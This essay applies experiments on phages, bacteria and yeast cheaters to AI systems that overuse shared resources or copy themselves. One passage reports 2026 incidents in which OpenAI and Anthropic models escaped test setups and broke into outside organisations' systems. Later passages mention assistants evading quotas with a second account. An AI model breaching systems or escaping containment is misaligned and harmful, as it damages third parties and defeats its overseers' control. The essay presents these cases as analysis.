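Computer viruses and worms already copy themselves without permission. A comment on Boudry's blog points out that they have circulated since the 1980s without bringing down the internet. Boudry expects a similar arms race between feral AIs and their pursuers, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Worms are a good precedent for uncontrolled copying but a weaker one for evolution, because programmers usually write the new versions, although some worms alter their own code to avoid detection.

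Self-copying software can overuse a shared resource without any evolution, as an early worm showed. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that checked whether a computer already had a copy. He feared that administrators would make their computers falsely report one, so he had the worm install another copy anyway one time in seven. That rate was too high, and the copies accumulated until machines became so slow that their owners noticed.

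In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations.

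The causes differed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with the company running the test had left the connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI's models had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

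These incidents weaken one assumption behind domestication, that people control copying because they control the computers. A system that can break into other people's machines could store a copy where nobody would be deciding whether to keep it. The incidents are not evidence that AI has gone feral, though, because breaking into a computer is not reproduction.

### Control over copying and restraint

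Even if people keep complete control over which AI systems reproduce, they could still select for overuse. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons", the best-known description of a ruined commons, cattle strip the pasture even though herders decide how many to keep, because each herder gains by adding one more. People also controlled the spread of the exploiters in the common-pool game, which spread only when people copied them.

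Boudry's point about the variety of breeders is also weaker here. Dog breeders wanted different dogs, so breeds diverged. Users of a shared service may want different personalities in their assistants, but nearly all of them want quick answers. If sending more requests gets quicker answers, thousands of users choosing independently will favour assistants that send more.

The airline example has a similar limit. Passengers reward safety because they are the ones who die in a crash. They have much less reason to choose an airline because it adds less to airport congestion, since most of the benefit goes to other people. A market can therefore favour AI systems that are safe for their buyers but do little to protect what everyone shares.

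Two of Hintze's lineages show how much the outcome depends on what the selector counts. In one, fitness included the computation needed to make a copy, which fell more than 20,000-fold. In the other, only the score in the block-catching game counted. An early mutation doubled the computation needed for most copies, and nothing selected against it. These were single lineages with their own computing budgets, so the savings reflected efficiency, not restraint towards others. But a developer who ranks assistants only by their answers will likewise not select against those that send more requests.

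Better methods of selection do not correct a bad criterion. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the ones that an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, generating more variants only leads the agents to that behaviour faster, while their scores improve. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but in a commons the resource may be gone by then.

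The ability to act on forecasts gives people one advantage over nature. Natural selection cannot act against predators that overhunt until their prey run short. A fisheries manager can ban a net because it would empty the sea in ten years, and the operator of a shared service can refuse an assistant that would overload it. Both need the authority to impose the decision on everyone who uses the resource.

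## Does overuse come back to harm the overuser? Experiments with viruses and bacteria

Where nobody can ban an overuser, restraint can spread only if overuse harms the overuser more than restrained rivals. The argument that selection favours exploitation assumes that most of the damage falls on others, whereas the patch models assume that it stays near whoever caused it. Viruses and bacteria are useful for testing where the damage falls, because experimenters can control which ones meet and follow many generations in a few weeks.

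### Viruses in 192 wells

The biologist Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2006. They used the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). T4 multiplies inside a bacterium and then bursts it, releasing new phages. The team spread the two over 192 wells, small pits in plastic plates, each holding a separate population. A well's population could easily die out, but migrants from other wells could restart it.

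Migrants moved between neighbouring wells in one treatment and between any two wells in the other. The treatments were otherwise the same. Kerr's team judged the phages that evolved by their productivity, meaning how many phages a strain yields when it has a supply of bacteria to itself, and their competitive ability, meaning how well a strain does when it shares the bacteria with another strain.

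When migrants could go anywhere, rapacious phages evolved. These phages displaced prudent ones when both shared the same bacteria, even though they were less productive on their own. Prudent phages dominated when migrants could reach only neighbouring wells.

It may seem odd that the better competitor can be the less productive strain. Nahum and colleagues explain it with a standard model in which victims V multiply at rate β, exploiters E attack them at rate λ, and exploiters die at rate δ:

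dV/dt = βV − λVE

dE/dt = λVE − δE

The victim and exploiter populations balance when V = δ/λ and E = β/λ, so doubling the attack rate λ halves both. An exploiter with the doubled rate can live on half as many victims. If it arrives among restrained exploiters, it multiplies until victims are too scarce to support the restrained ones. It then replaces them, but its population is only half as large as theirs was.

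When phages could migrate to any well, the descendants of rapacious phages kept reaching fresh bacteria, often in wells that prudent phages had not used up. With local migration, they were more likely to land in wells where their own relatives had already killed the bacteria.

Migration also affected whether anything survived. Nothing recolonises an empty well if there is too little migration, but too much makes the populations in all the wells rise and fall together, so they are more likely to all die out at once.

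In a later experiment with T4, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, 2010) traced the overuse to mutations at a single place in the phage's genome, called *rI*. These mutations were enough to explain why the better competitors were less productive, and they were more common when migration was unrestricted. The "r" stands for rapid lysis, or bursting. When more phages attack a bacterium that T4 has already infected, which tends to happen when uninfected bacteria are scarce, ordinary T4 delays the burst and makes more offspring in the meantime. The *rI* mutants burst the cell without the delay, so a very small genetic change can remove restraint.

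The old argument over kin and group selection extends to such results. In *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world*, Wild, Gardner and West dispute the claim that these results reveal adaptation above the level of the individual, but their objection does not affect the finding about migration.

### Bacteria that beat one another in a circle

Kerr later worked with Joshua Nahum and Brittany Harding on three strains of *E. coli* that compete like rock, paper and scissors. The producer strain makes two toxins, which kill the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because making the toxins and being immune to them slows growth even more.

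The team followed the resistant strain because it had the most room to improve. Resistance initially slows growth, but bacteria often acquire further mutations that compensate, so the strain should have evolved to grow faster. Faster growth can endanger a patch of resistant bacteria, though, because the patch displaces the producers next to it. Those producers were killing the sensitive bacteria that would otherwise overrun the patch.

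There were three treatments, each with five replicates:

- all three strains, with migration between neighbouring wells;
- all three strains, with migration between any wells;
- the resistant strain alone, with migration between neighbouring wells.

Every 12 hours the team moved a fortieth of each well's contents into fresh broth. Each well also had a one-in-three chance of receiving migrants from one other well. After 36 transfers, or 18 days, the team took eight samples of the resistant strain from each replicate and let each compete with its ancestor.

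The resistant bacteria were the weakest competitors where migration was local and all three strains were present. They did significantly better in both other treatments. The team measured competitive success and inferred slow growth from it, which seems reasonable because the bacteria competed by growing in the same well for 12 hours.

Local migration was therefore not enough to produce restraint. Resistant bacteria living alone also had mostly close relatives as neighbours, but growing faster did not expose them to an enemy.

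### Was it only slow spread?

A less interesting possible explanation for the slow growth is that any useful mutation takes longer to spread through a population broken into patches. Fast-growing mutants may have appeared but not spread far by day 18.

Some evidence already counted against this. The resistant strain had gone through about as many cell divisions in each treatment, so it had similar opportunities to evolve. When the strain lived alone, local migration had not stopped fast-growing mutants from spreading. But in the full community, the other two strains separated the resistant patches, which could have slowed their spread.

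Nahum and colleagues used simulations to separate the two effects. They paired each simulated community with a "shadow" that contained only resistant bacteria. The shadow bacteria had to occupy the same wells as the community's resistant bacteria and migrate in the same way, but they mutated independently. Fast-growing mutants in the shadow therefore met the same barriers, but their growth could not make their patch disappear. If the barriers alone explained the slow growth, the shadow bacteria should have evolved to grow as slowly as the resistant bacteria in the community.

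After 100 cycles the barriers accounted for part of the difference, but growth in the full community was still slower. The team also ran a version in which it shuffled the wells that held only resistant bacteria, so that fast growers no longer stayed together. Restraint did not last in that version, and after 400 cycles the shadow bacteria grew as fast as the shuffled ones, so the barriers had only delayed the fast growers. Growth in the full community remained slow because patches of fast growers were more likely to be lost.

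In one simulated run, for example, a patch of fast-growing mutants spread at the expense of the ordinary resistant bacteria for at least 80 cycles. It then eliminated the producers beside it and died out.

In the simulations, communities tended to lose strains in the long run when migrants could go anywhere. All three strains survived 36 transfers in the laboratory version of this treatment, but they might not have survived many more.

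### An insect virus in soft and hard food

Michael Boots and Michael Mealor tested the idea with a virus that infects larvae of the Indian meal moth. The larvae live inside their food and catch the virus mostly by eating infected dead larvae. They cannot move as far in harder food, so the virus stays more local. *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations* (Yong, 2008) reports that after 40 weeks the viruses from hard food were three times less infective than those from soft food.

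*Spatial Heterogeneity in Ecology* (Mealor, 2004) describes in detail what seems to be the same experiment. Mealor kept four populations in each of three foods, which were soft, medium and hard. Young larvae moved about 10.7 centimetres in soft food and 2.8 in hard food. An established infection always kills, so restraint here could only mean being less likely to infect a larva in the first place. To test this, Mealor extracted virus from each population and fed it to fresh larvae. Virus from soft food killed 51 per cent of them on average, and virus from hard food killed 26 per cent. Food of medium stiffness made no significant difference.

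Mealor calculated infectivity by dividing larval deaths by a machine's count of virus particles, but these counts look unreliable. Diluting a sample a thousandfold should cut the count a thousandfold, yet the average count for samples from soft food fell by only about two thirds. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. We can be more confident about its direction, because samples from hard food killed fewer larvae even though the machine counted more particles in them.

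The less infective virus did not leave its hosts better off. In hard food, populations with the virus were about 42 per cent smaller than those without it, while in medium food the difference was only 4 per cent. Mealor suggests that larvae crowded together in hard food were more likely to meet and eat an infected neighbour. So a resource can suffer badly even when selection has made its exploiters more restrained.

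In a later experiment with the same moth and virus, Visher (2022), in *Trade-offs and heterogeneities in host-parasite interactions*, expected restraint in sticky food but found it in loose food. The virus seems to have spread less far in the loose food from one round of infection to the next, perhaps because larvae in the sticky food climbed out and crawled over its surface. If so, the result fits the theory, but an explanation found afterwards is weak support. The viruses from loose food were also restrained only towards the strain of moth they had evolved in, and tended to exploit an unfamiliar strain harder.

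### Phage lambda with and without mixing

Some viruses can infect a host without killing it. The phage lambda kills about 40 per cent of the bacteria it newly infects. In the rest, it inserts itself into the host's DNA and stays dormant, and the host passes the virus on when it divides. A mutant of lambda kills 96 per cent. In *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015) made the two compete on plates covered with uninfected bacteria.

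The experiment began with equal numbers of cells infected by each phage. The researchers left some plates undisturbed and mixed the bacteria on others by rolling small steel beads over the surface for 30 seconds or 24 hours. The most thorough mixing lasted 24 hours with liquid on the plate. After one day on undisturbed plates, the mutant had fallen about a hundredfold relative to ordinary lambda, to roughly one infected cell in a hundred. On the wet, fully mixed plates, it had risen about fivefold by the same measure, to roughly five in six. The two milder mixing treatments gave results in between.

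Ordinary lambda benefits from sparing its host partly because a dormant phage blocks most later infections of the same cell. The mutant therefore cannot easily take over the bacteria that ordinary lambda has left alive. On an undisturbed plate, the mutant soon runs out of uninfected bacteria nearby, while mixing keeps bringing it new ones. The prudent phages in Kerr's wells seem to have lacked this protection, since rapacious phages displaced them wherever the two met.

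This experiment compared two existing strains for only three days, so it provides little evidence about the long run. In the model that Berngruber and colleagues built alongside it, the virulent mutant's share grew at first because uninfected hosts were plentiful, but the prudent phage outcompeted it once those hosts became scarce. This happened at every level of mixing, although mixing made the mutant's early gains much larger.

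Selection can also favour a less infective phage for reasons that involve little sacrifice. *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages* describes a mutation that made a phage slower to attach to bacteria. The mutant formed larger patches on the plate, with more phages per unit area. A simulation suggested that this happens because a less "sticky" phage drifts further before it attaches.

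### When scarcity favours fast killing

*Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* (Leggett, Wild and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a different phage. Some strains killed their hosts in about 29 minutes and others in about 37. The faster strains did better inside a bacterium they shared with a rival but spread less well to new hosts.

The phages stayed in their wells for either 8 or 24 hours at a time. Bacteria became scarcer in the 24-hour periods, and fast killing prevailed even when each well began with a single strain. In the 8-hour periods, slower killing evolved only in wells that began with a single strain.

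Leggett and colleagues argue that the fast-killing viruses were prudent in one respect, because they spread poorly and so used up the local bacteria more slowly, even though they killed each one quickly. The experiment selected among strains in which fast killing and poor spread already went together. It also did not test local migration, because the team pooled all the wells between periods. But it does show that whether a strain counts as restrained can depend on the measure used.

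### What corresponds to migration for AI systems

Applying these experiments to AI is an inference by analogy. In Kerr's experiment, migration between wells both spread a viral strain and brought it to fresh bacteria after it had used up its own. Copying a model or a prompt also spreads it, but the copies may not reach a fresh resource. That depends on whether they all draw on one pool or on many separate ones.

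| | Many separate pools | One global pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied step by step, after a trial** | Closest to local migration: an overuser spoils its own pool before it spreads | Restrained and greedy systems suffer alike, so a trial reveals little |
| **Copied everywhere at once** | Each copy harms its own user, but may spread before the harm shows | The worst case for restraint: fast spread and shared damage |

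Copying prompts between offices resembles unrestricted migration, but a delay before copying could have some of the effect on AI that distance had on the phages. Suppose the number of offices using a greedy prompt doubles every week, and the prompt takes six weeks to ruin an office's database. By the time the first office has a reason to drop it, 64 offices are using it. If offices adopted only prompts that had run elsewhere for six weeks without trouble, the greedy prompt would never leave the first office.

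The *rI* mutation also has a fairly close counterpart in software. Programmers often make software wait longer each time a busy service refuses a request. Changing a single line can remove that wait, and an assistant that doesn't wait will usually get its answers sooner. If the line is in a shared template, the change can reach every user of the template at the next update.

Copying a strategy everywhere at once also leaves no untouched places from which a population might recover. In the wells, too much migration made all the populations more likely to die out together. Similarly, if a thousand offices adopt the same greedy prompt in the same week, they may all lose their databases in the same month.

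If one model ends up everywhere, it shares every pool only with copies of itself, so all the damage it does falls on its own lineage. Selection still cannot favour restraint in that case, although Hamilton's rule might seem to, because selection requires competing variants. An overuser can suffer badly and still keep its place if no restrained rival is doing better elsewhere. Restraint would then depend on the developer changing the model in response to the damage, which is foresight rather than selection.

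Slower copying would also hold back frugal variants, because they spread by the same route as greedy ones. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities*, a phage showed no detectable evolution during 40 weeks in closed containers. When material moved between containers, new variants spread and replaced the old ones. A company that let nothing in from outside might keep out greedy prompts but also miss every improvement.

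The operator of a resource can often divide it among users, which may matter more than how fast prompts travel. Suppose a service can handle 100,000 requests a minute and gives each of 1,000 accounts a quota of 100. An assistant that wastes its quota delays only its own user, who then has a reason to replace it. The requests a frugal assistant saves remain available to its own user, much as lambda's dormant copies keep rivals out of the cells it has spared. Charging for each request has a similar effect. Many AI services already charge for use or limit it by account, so in this respect they resemble the undisturbed plate more than the mixed one.

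Quotas keep the damage local only if the service can supply them all at once and users cannot evade them. If the operator sets quotas of 200 because most accounts are usually idle, heavy users can again slow the service for everybody. An assistant that can open a second account escapes the limit as a phage escapes an exhausted well. Partial limits may even do harm, as Lion and Boots found for parasites that spread mostly to neighbours but sometimes further. It is unknown whether they would have a similar effect on AI systems.

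The resistant bacteria that lived alone suggest that separate accounts are not sufficient either. If an office has its own account and an unlimited budget, an assistant that uses less gains no advantage. Visher's viruses also suggest that restraint may not carry over to a new setting. If users select assistants for using little of a metered service, the same assistants may still overuse a free one.

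Whether overuse harms the overuser can depend heavily on how others respond, as the crawlers that overloaded small websites show. If a site's owner identifies the crawler responsible and blocks it, the company that runs it loses access to the site. If the owner cannot tell the crawlers apart and puts the whole site behind a login, the careful crawlers lose as much as the careless one. The developers who held back then get nothing in return, and human readers lose open access to the site.

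## Do cheats take over, coexist or cause collapse? Experiments with microbes that share goods

Unlike the bacteria in Kerr's wells, a public good lasts only while microbes keep producing it. Cheats use the good without spending resources to make it, so they should outgrow the producers and eventually replace them. This happens in some laboratory cultures. In others the two types coexist, and in a few the producers become more common.

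### One per cent of the sugar

Budding yeast, the species that bakers and brewers use, grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. When it has only sucrose (table sugar), it makes an enzyme called invertase, which splits sucrose into glucose and fructose just outside the cell membrane. The cell that made the enzyme keeps about 1 per cent of the freed sugar, and the rest drifts away and feeds other cells.

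In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden mixed these producers with an engineered strain that makes no invertase. In most cases the two strains ended up coexisting, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013). *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* (Rodríguez Amor and Dal Bello, 2019) attributes this to the 1 per cent of the sugar that producers keep. When producers are rare, simple sugar is scarce and the little they keep gives them an advantage. When producers are common, every cell has plenty of sugar, and cheats do better because they don't use resources to make the enzyme.

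An invented example shows how these two effects balance. Let p be the share of producers. Each producer frees one unit of sugar, keeps 0.01 of it and loses the rest to a pool that all cells share equally. Suppose that a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it gets, so that the first grains matter most, and that making the enzyme costs 0.02 units of growth. Then growth is

√(0.01 + 0.99p) − 0.02 for a producer, and

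√(0.99p) for a cheat.

| Share of producers | Growth of a producer | Growth of a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5.8% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Almost all | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Producers grow faster than cheats when they make up less than 5.8 per cent of the population and more slowly when they make up more, so the mixture settles at 5.8 per cent producers.

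This depends on the curve relating growth to sugar. If growth simply equalled the amount of sugar, the private share would always add 0.01 to a producer's growth and making the enzyme would always subtract 0.02, so cheats would win whatever the mixture. The public-goods game that Willis and colleagues used is linear in the same way, because a contribution returns the same amount to its contributor however many others contribute. With the square root, the private share adds 0.1 when there is no other sugar and only 0.005 when everyone produces. Producers would win if making the enzyme reduced growth by less than 0.005, and cheats would win if it reduced growth by more than 0.1. Between those values, the two coexist. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes the same three outcomes for yeast, depending on how much making invertase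 reduces growth and what share of the sugar producers capture.

The real disadvantage of making the enzyme seems to be small. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* reports a figure of 0.35 per cent for cells forced to make it. It also reports that when the yeast grew on plates, cheats gained where cells were dense, while producers gained where cells were sparse because most cheats were too far from a producer to get much sugar.

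### Was it ever a dilemma?

*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) argues that coexistence in yeast should not have surprised anyone. The equation biologists most often use for such contests assumes that the competing types would grow equally fast if they did not affect each other. That assumption fails for yeast, because a small population of producers grows faster on sucrose than a small population of cheats.

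They give an example with invented numbers. Let P and C be the densities of producers and cheats. Each producer multiplies at rate r − 3P − 5C, and each cheat at rate 1 + P − 4C, so cheats grow faster when producers are present but slow the producers' growth. A population of cheats alone stops growing at C = 1/4, where a newly arrived producer multiplies at rate r − 5/4. If both types have the same basic growth rate (r = 1), the producer's rate is negative and producers cannot return. If the producers' basic growth rate is more than 25 per cent higher than the cheats', producers can return and the two types coexist.

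Tarnita and Traulsen also object to words such as "cheater" and "public good" because they lead biologists to expect a tragedy. The words are harmless if they describe only who gives up resources and who benefits, but the point about growth rates is important. Nobody can predict that cheats will win just from seeing that one type uses its own resources to make something another type uses. For instance, an AI assistant that adds answers to a shared archive may often need those answers again itself.

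### Spirals

In the payoff example, everyone grows more slowly at the balance point than in a population of only producers. The population need not be smaller, because a slow-growing culture may still fill its container by the end of the day. To find out whether populations with cheats are smaller, Sanchez and Gore (2013, *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*) tracked both the size of yeast populations and the share of producers in them.

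The experimenters grew producers and cheats together in small wells of sucrose medium for almost a day, then diluted each culture 667-fold into fresh medium, and repeated this daily. The producers carried a yellow fluorescent protein and the cheats a red one, so a machine could count each type. Earlier experiments had started every growth cycle at the same density, which hid any effect of cheats on later population size.

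Cultures of producers alone either died out or quickly reached a stable size, depending on how many cells they started with. A sparse culture frees too little sugar to replace the cells it loses at each dilution. The first four mixed cultures looked much more erratic, with the numbers of producers and cheats both rising and falling over several days. Sanchez and Gore saw a pattern only when they plotted population size against the share of producers.

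They then started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers, and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. Cultures that started with enough cells traced spirals on the plot. Allen and Nowak explain that when there are too few producers, sugar runs short and the population shrinks. In a sparse population, the sugar that producers keep gives them an advantage, so their share rises, sugar becomes more plentiful and the population grows. Cheats then multiply faster than producers, the share of producers falls, and the cycle begins again. Another 60 cultures, started near the centre of the spirals and followed for eight days, moved in the same way.

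The other cultures in the first set died out even though their share of producers was rising, because they had too few cells left to recover in time. A rising share of producers therefore does not by itself show that a population is safe.

The surviving cultures settled at 8.6 per cent producers, with about 57,800 cells per microlitre. Cultures of producers alone settled at about 59,600, a difference of 3 per cent, which is within the measurement error. Cheats therefore made up more than nine tenths of the population without making it measurably smaller.

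MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* that a mixture of cheats and producers can even do better than producers alone in yeast growing on sucrose. Meadows (2010) notes in *The Upside of Slackers* that about a tenth of yeast strains are cheats.

### The same output with less resilience

Sanchez and Gore next diluted settled populations 32,000-fold instead of 667-fold for a single day. All six populations of producers alone recovered, while all six populations that mixed producers with cheats died out.

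The number of producers left in each well explains the difference. A well held 200 microlitres, so after the shock each one, pure or mixed, started with roughly 360 or 370 cells. All of these were producers in the pure wells, but only about 30 were in the mixed wells, too few to free the sugar the population needed.

The team repeated the test with ten strengths of dilution. The strongest dilution that a mixed population could survive was about a fifth of what a population of only producers could survive. Measuring population size alone would not have revealed this loss of resilience.

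How quickly conditions got worse also mattered. When Sanchez and Gore raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, all six pure populations survived but five of the six mixed ones died. When they paused at 1,333-fold for ten days, all six mixed populations survived. Mixed populations also survived when the dilution rose in many small steps. Harsher conditions make sugar scarcer, which favours producers, so a mixed population can adapt by becoming richer in producers. This takes several days, which is too slow when the change is sudden.

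These experiments were small, with six populations in each group, and tested only dilution. Sanchez and Gore expect that a temporary change in temperature, acidity or sugar would have similar effects.

The archive that AI assistants share could have the same hidden weakness. Suppose 1,000 assistants use it, each contributor can add ten answers a day, and an update to the outside service makes 10,000 stored answers wrong. If all the assistants contribute, they can replace the answers in one day. If only 86 contribute, they need about 12 days, and by then many users may have stopped relying on the archive. On an ordinary day, when few answers go out of date, the archive would look equally good with 86 contributors or 1,000.

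### When cheats destroy the population

Yeast producers can recover from low numbers because they keep some of the sugar. In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, cheats can keep their advantage for longer. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes how tens of thousands of starving cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into spores. The rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants make few spores by themselves but more than their share in a mound with normal cells.

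In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer took mixtures of cheats and normal cells through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. The outcome depended on the cheat. Some cheats persisted at high frequency without much effect on population size, and some persisted after a severe crash. Others died out while the normal cells survived. In some mixtures, cheats became common and then the whole population went extinct.

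The mounds help to explain why collapse can be sudden. One well-studied mutant lacks a signal needed to build them. When it is mixed with normal cells, mounds form if half the cells are normal, only a few form if a third are, and none form if a fifth are. The cheats can therefore do well until shortly before the mounds they depend on stop forming.

In evolutionary suicide, selection favours a trait that helps the individuals that have it but drives their population extinct. The review *Approaches to Macroevolution* also includes cases in which the trait only makes the population so vulnerable that chance events wipe it out. Each new variant may outcompete the one before it right up until the population dies out.

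Theory mostly predicts evolutionary suicide where a small population cannot sustain itself, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Suppose that N is a population's density as a share of the most its space allows, and a is the amount of an essential public good that the average member makes. Let growth per head be

aN(1 − N) − 0.1.

Growth is low when N is small, because there are few producers nearby, and low when N is close to 1, because of crowding. The 0.1 is the death rate. The population can persist only if a is at least 0.4:

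| Average production (a) | Density at which the population settles | Density below which it dies out | Largest sudden loss it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 87% | 13% | 85% |
| 0.60 | 79% | 21% | 73% |
| 0.45 | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.41 | 58% | 42% | 27% |
| 0.39 | Dies out | – | – |

In a large, well-mixed population, a member that makes a little less of the good saves resources and loses almost none of the benefit. Selection therefore keeps lowering a, and nothing stops it at 0.4. The population is still at half its maximum density just before it disappears. Mathematicians call such a point a fold bifurcation, because the stable density and the danger line meet there and both vanish. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes evolving past a fold as a common route to evolutionary suicide in models.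 It also describes another route, in which a predator evolves until a competitor can move in and drive it extinct.

Evolution can stabilise a population for a long time and still end in extinction. In the models in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, the way individuals choose where to live usually evolved to dampen swings in population size. With a strong Allee effect, where a population shrinks once it falls below a threshold size, it sometimes evolved until the population collapsed.

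Few biologists have looked for evolutionary suicide in experiments, so there is far more theory about it than evidence. The mathematical work on cheats is also recent. *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* analyses a model in which cheats cause a whole population of microbes to collapse, and reports finding no earlier rigorous mathematical analysis of such a collapse.

The yeast in Sanchez and Gore's experiment also had an Allee effect, but cheats did not drive it extinct. When cheats invaded a settled population of producers, the population spiralled to a state in which both coexisted. As sugar ran short, producers gained the advantage before the population fell to the threshold below which it would die out. Evolutionary suicide requires selection to keep favouring cheats until the population reaches that threshold.

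### Collapse that brings producers back

A crash can itself help producers, if it leaves the survivors in small separate groups. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, began with a model of a public-goods game like the one Willis and colleagues used. If a group has i producers and j cheats, each producer pays 1 and every contribution triples in value, each member receives

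3i / (i + j).

One producer among four cheats receives 0.6 but loses 1 by producing, so it ends up with −0.4 while each cheat has 0.6. A producer alone receives 3 and ends up with 2. Cheats without a producer get nothing. Producers therefore do badly among many cheats and well alone or with other producers.

The team then engineered two strains of *Escherichia coli*. Producers release a signal molecule that lets cells tolerate an antibiotic, and cheats respond to the signal without making it. The researchers spread a mixture of the two over many wells, let it grow, added the antibiotic, and counted all the survivors together.

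In the first round each well began with about 10,000 cells, so all the wells had nearly the same mixture and producers could not separate from cheats. Where only 20 per cent of the cells were producers, the population shrank sharply, and a higher dose of antibiotic made it shrink further. After the worst crash only a few cells were left to put in each well for the next round, so the mixture varied widely between wells by chance. If 20 per cent of the cells are producers, the chance that a well contains only producers is one in five if it receives one cell, one in 25 if it receives two, and about one in ten million if it receives ten.

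Wells with only producers survived the antibiotic much more often than wells with only cheats. When the team combined the results, producers had typically become more common and the population had recovered. The crash had created the sharp differences between groups that Price's equation requires.

For most of the second round, however, the team tested pure wells separately and calculated the combined result, though it followed some complete sets of wells to the end. Cheats also sometimes survived without the signal, because a mutation had made them resistant to the antibiotic. The rescue works only if some producers survive and have somewhere to regrow. Similarly, AI agents that ruin a shared archive will not rebuild it if their users have already moved to something else.

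### Producers that keep more for themselves

Producers can also evolve. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, Raj and Saini (2024) grew equal numbers of yeast producers and cheats on sucrose. After one day, producers had fallen to about 30 per cent. After 200 generations, they had risen to about 70 per cent in all six lines.

The evolved producers grew no faster than their ancestors when grown alone on sucrose, but they competed better against cheats. In every line, the team found extra copies of DNA segments containing genes for carrying sugar into the cell. The producers had most likely begun to capture more of the sugar they released. This is an inference from the DNA, since the team did not measure how much sugar each cell kept.

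The cheats may not have caused the change. Producers that evolved on sucrose without cheats had improved about as much when the team later tested them against the original cheats. The producers may have been adapting to scarce sugar and become resistant to cheats as a side effect. It is also possible that the cheats would have caught up after more generations.

When a producer keeps more of the good for itself, cheats are less of a threat, but everyone who relied on the producer gets less. If AI developers responded to freeloaders by making their assistants store answers in private archives, the assistants would again benefit from producing answers, but the common archive would shrink.

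Raj and Saini mention another yeast experiment, by Adam Waite and Wenying Shou, in which cheats often outcompeted the producers and the population crashed. The result depended partly on which strain first acquired a useful mutation, so identical cultures could have opposite fates.

Some producers evolve to attack cheats. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes a strain of *Myxococcus* that evolved to suppress a cheat that had long exploited it. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes cyanide, which harms cheats that cannot make the enzyme to break it down.

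### A strain that needs nobody

*Pseudomonas* also makes pyoverdine, a molecule that collects iron from the surroundings. In *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) grew pyoverdine producers in shaken cultures with cheats that could use the molecule but not make it. Within ten days, or about 50 generations, cheats had displaced the producers in 11 of 12 cultures. Some of these cheats were new mutants that had arisen from the producers.

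Producers kept about 5 per cent of their pyoverdine, a larger share than yeast keeps of its sugar. But making it took away about 20 per cent of the benefit it brought, so the share they kept did not make up for that loss. Cheats grown alone reached only about 7 per cent of the density that producers reached.

The team then added a "loner", a natural strain that makes a different pyoverdine, which neither the producer nor the cheat can use. This pyoverdine works only 74 per cent as well. With these measured values, and the full benefit of the producers' pyoverdine set at 1, the loner's net benefit is 0.74 − 0.20 = 0.54, whoever its neighbours are. A producer among producers gets 0.80, so it beats the loner. A cheat in a large group of producers gets about 0.95, so it beats the producer. A cheat among cheats gets nothing, so it loses to the loner. Each strain therefore beats one of the others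 and loses to the third, as in the rock–paper–scissors communities of Nahum and colleagues.

All three strains survived in all 12 cultures, and their proportions rose and fell in turn. The loner helps producers by taking up places that cheats would otherwise occupy, so each producer shares its pyoverdine with fewer users. In the model, this works only if most of the sharing is local. The researchers don't know what kept it local in the shaken cultures.

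The protection also held when mutants appeared that exploited the loner's pyoverdine. These mutants lost heavily to the original producers. When the team added them to the other three strains, they died out in three of six cultures and became rare in the rest. But ten days is a short time, and in the model the two kinds of cheat can take over together if production is a large enough burden.

An AI assistant that bypasses the shared archive and queries the outside service directly would be a kind of loner. It would get slower answers but would not depend on contributors. If the archive decayed, users could switch to the loner, and freeloading assistants would lose their advantage. That switch would bring contributors back only if somebody could then start an archive that few freeloaders used.

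### Conditions and outcomes

| Condition | Likely outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What producers keep is worth more than the cost, even when producers are common | Producers take over | The payoff example; Raj and Saini saw a move in this direction |
| What they keep is worth more than the cost only when producers are rare | Producers and cheats coexist, with less resilience | Sanchez and Gore |
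| What they keep is never worth the cost, and everyone mixes | Cheats take over and the good runs short | Inglis and colleagues, with two strains |
| Cheats keep their advantage, the good is essential, and a small population cannot regrow | Collapse | Some of Fiegna and Velicer's mixtures; models of evolutionary suicide |
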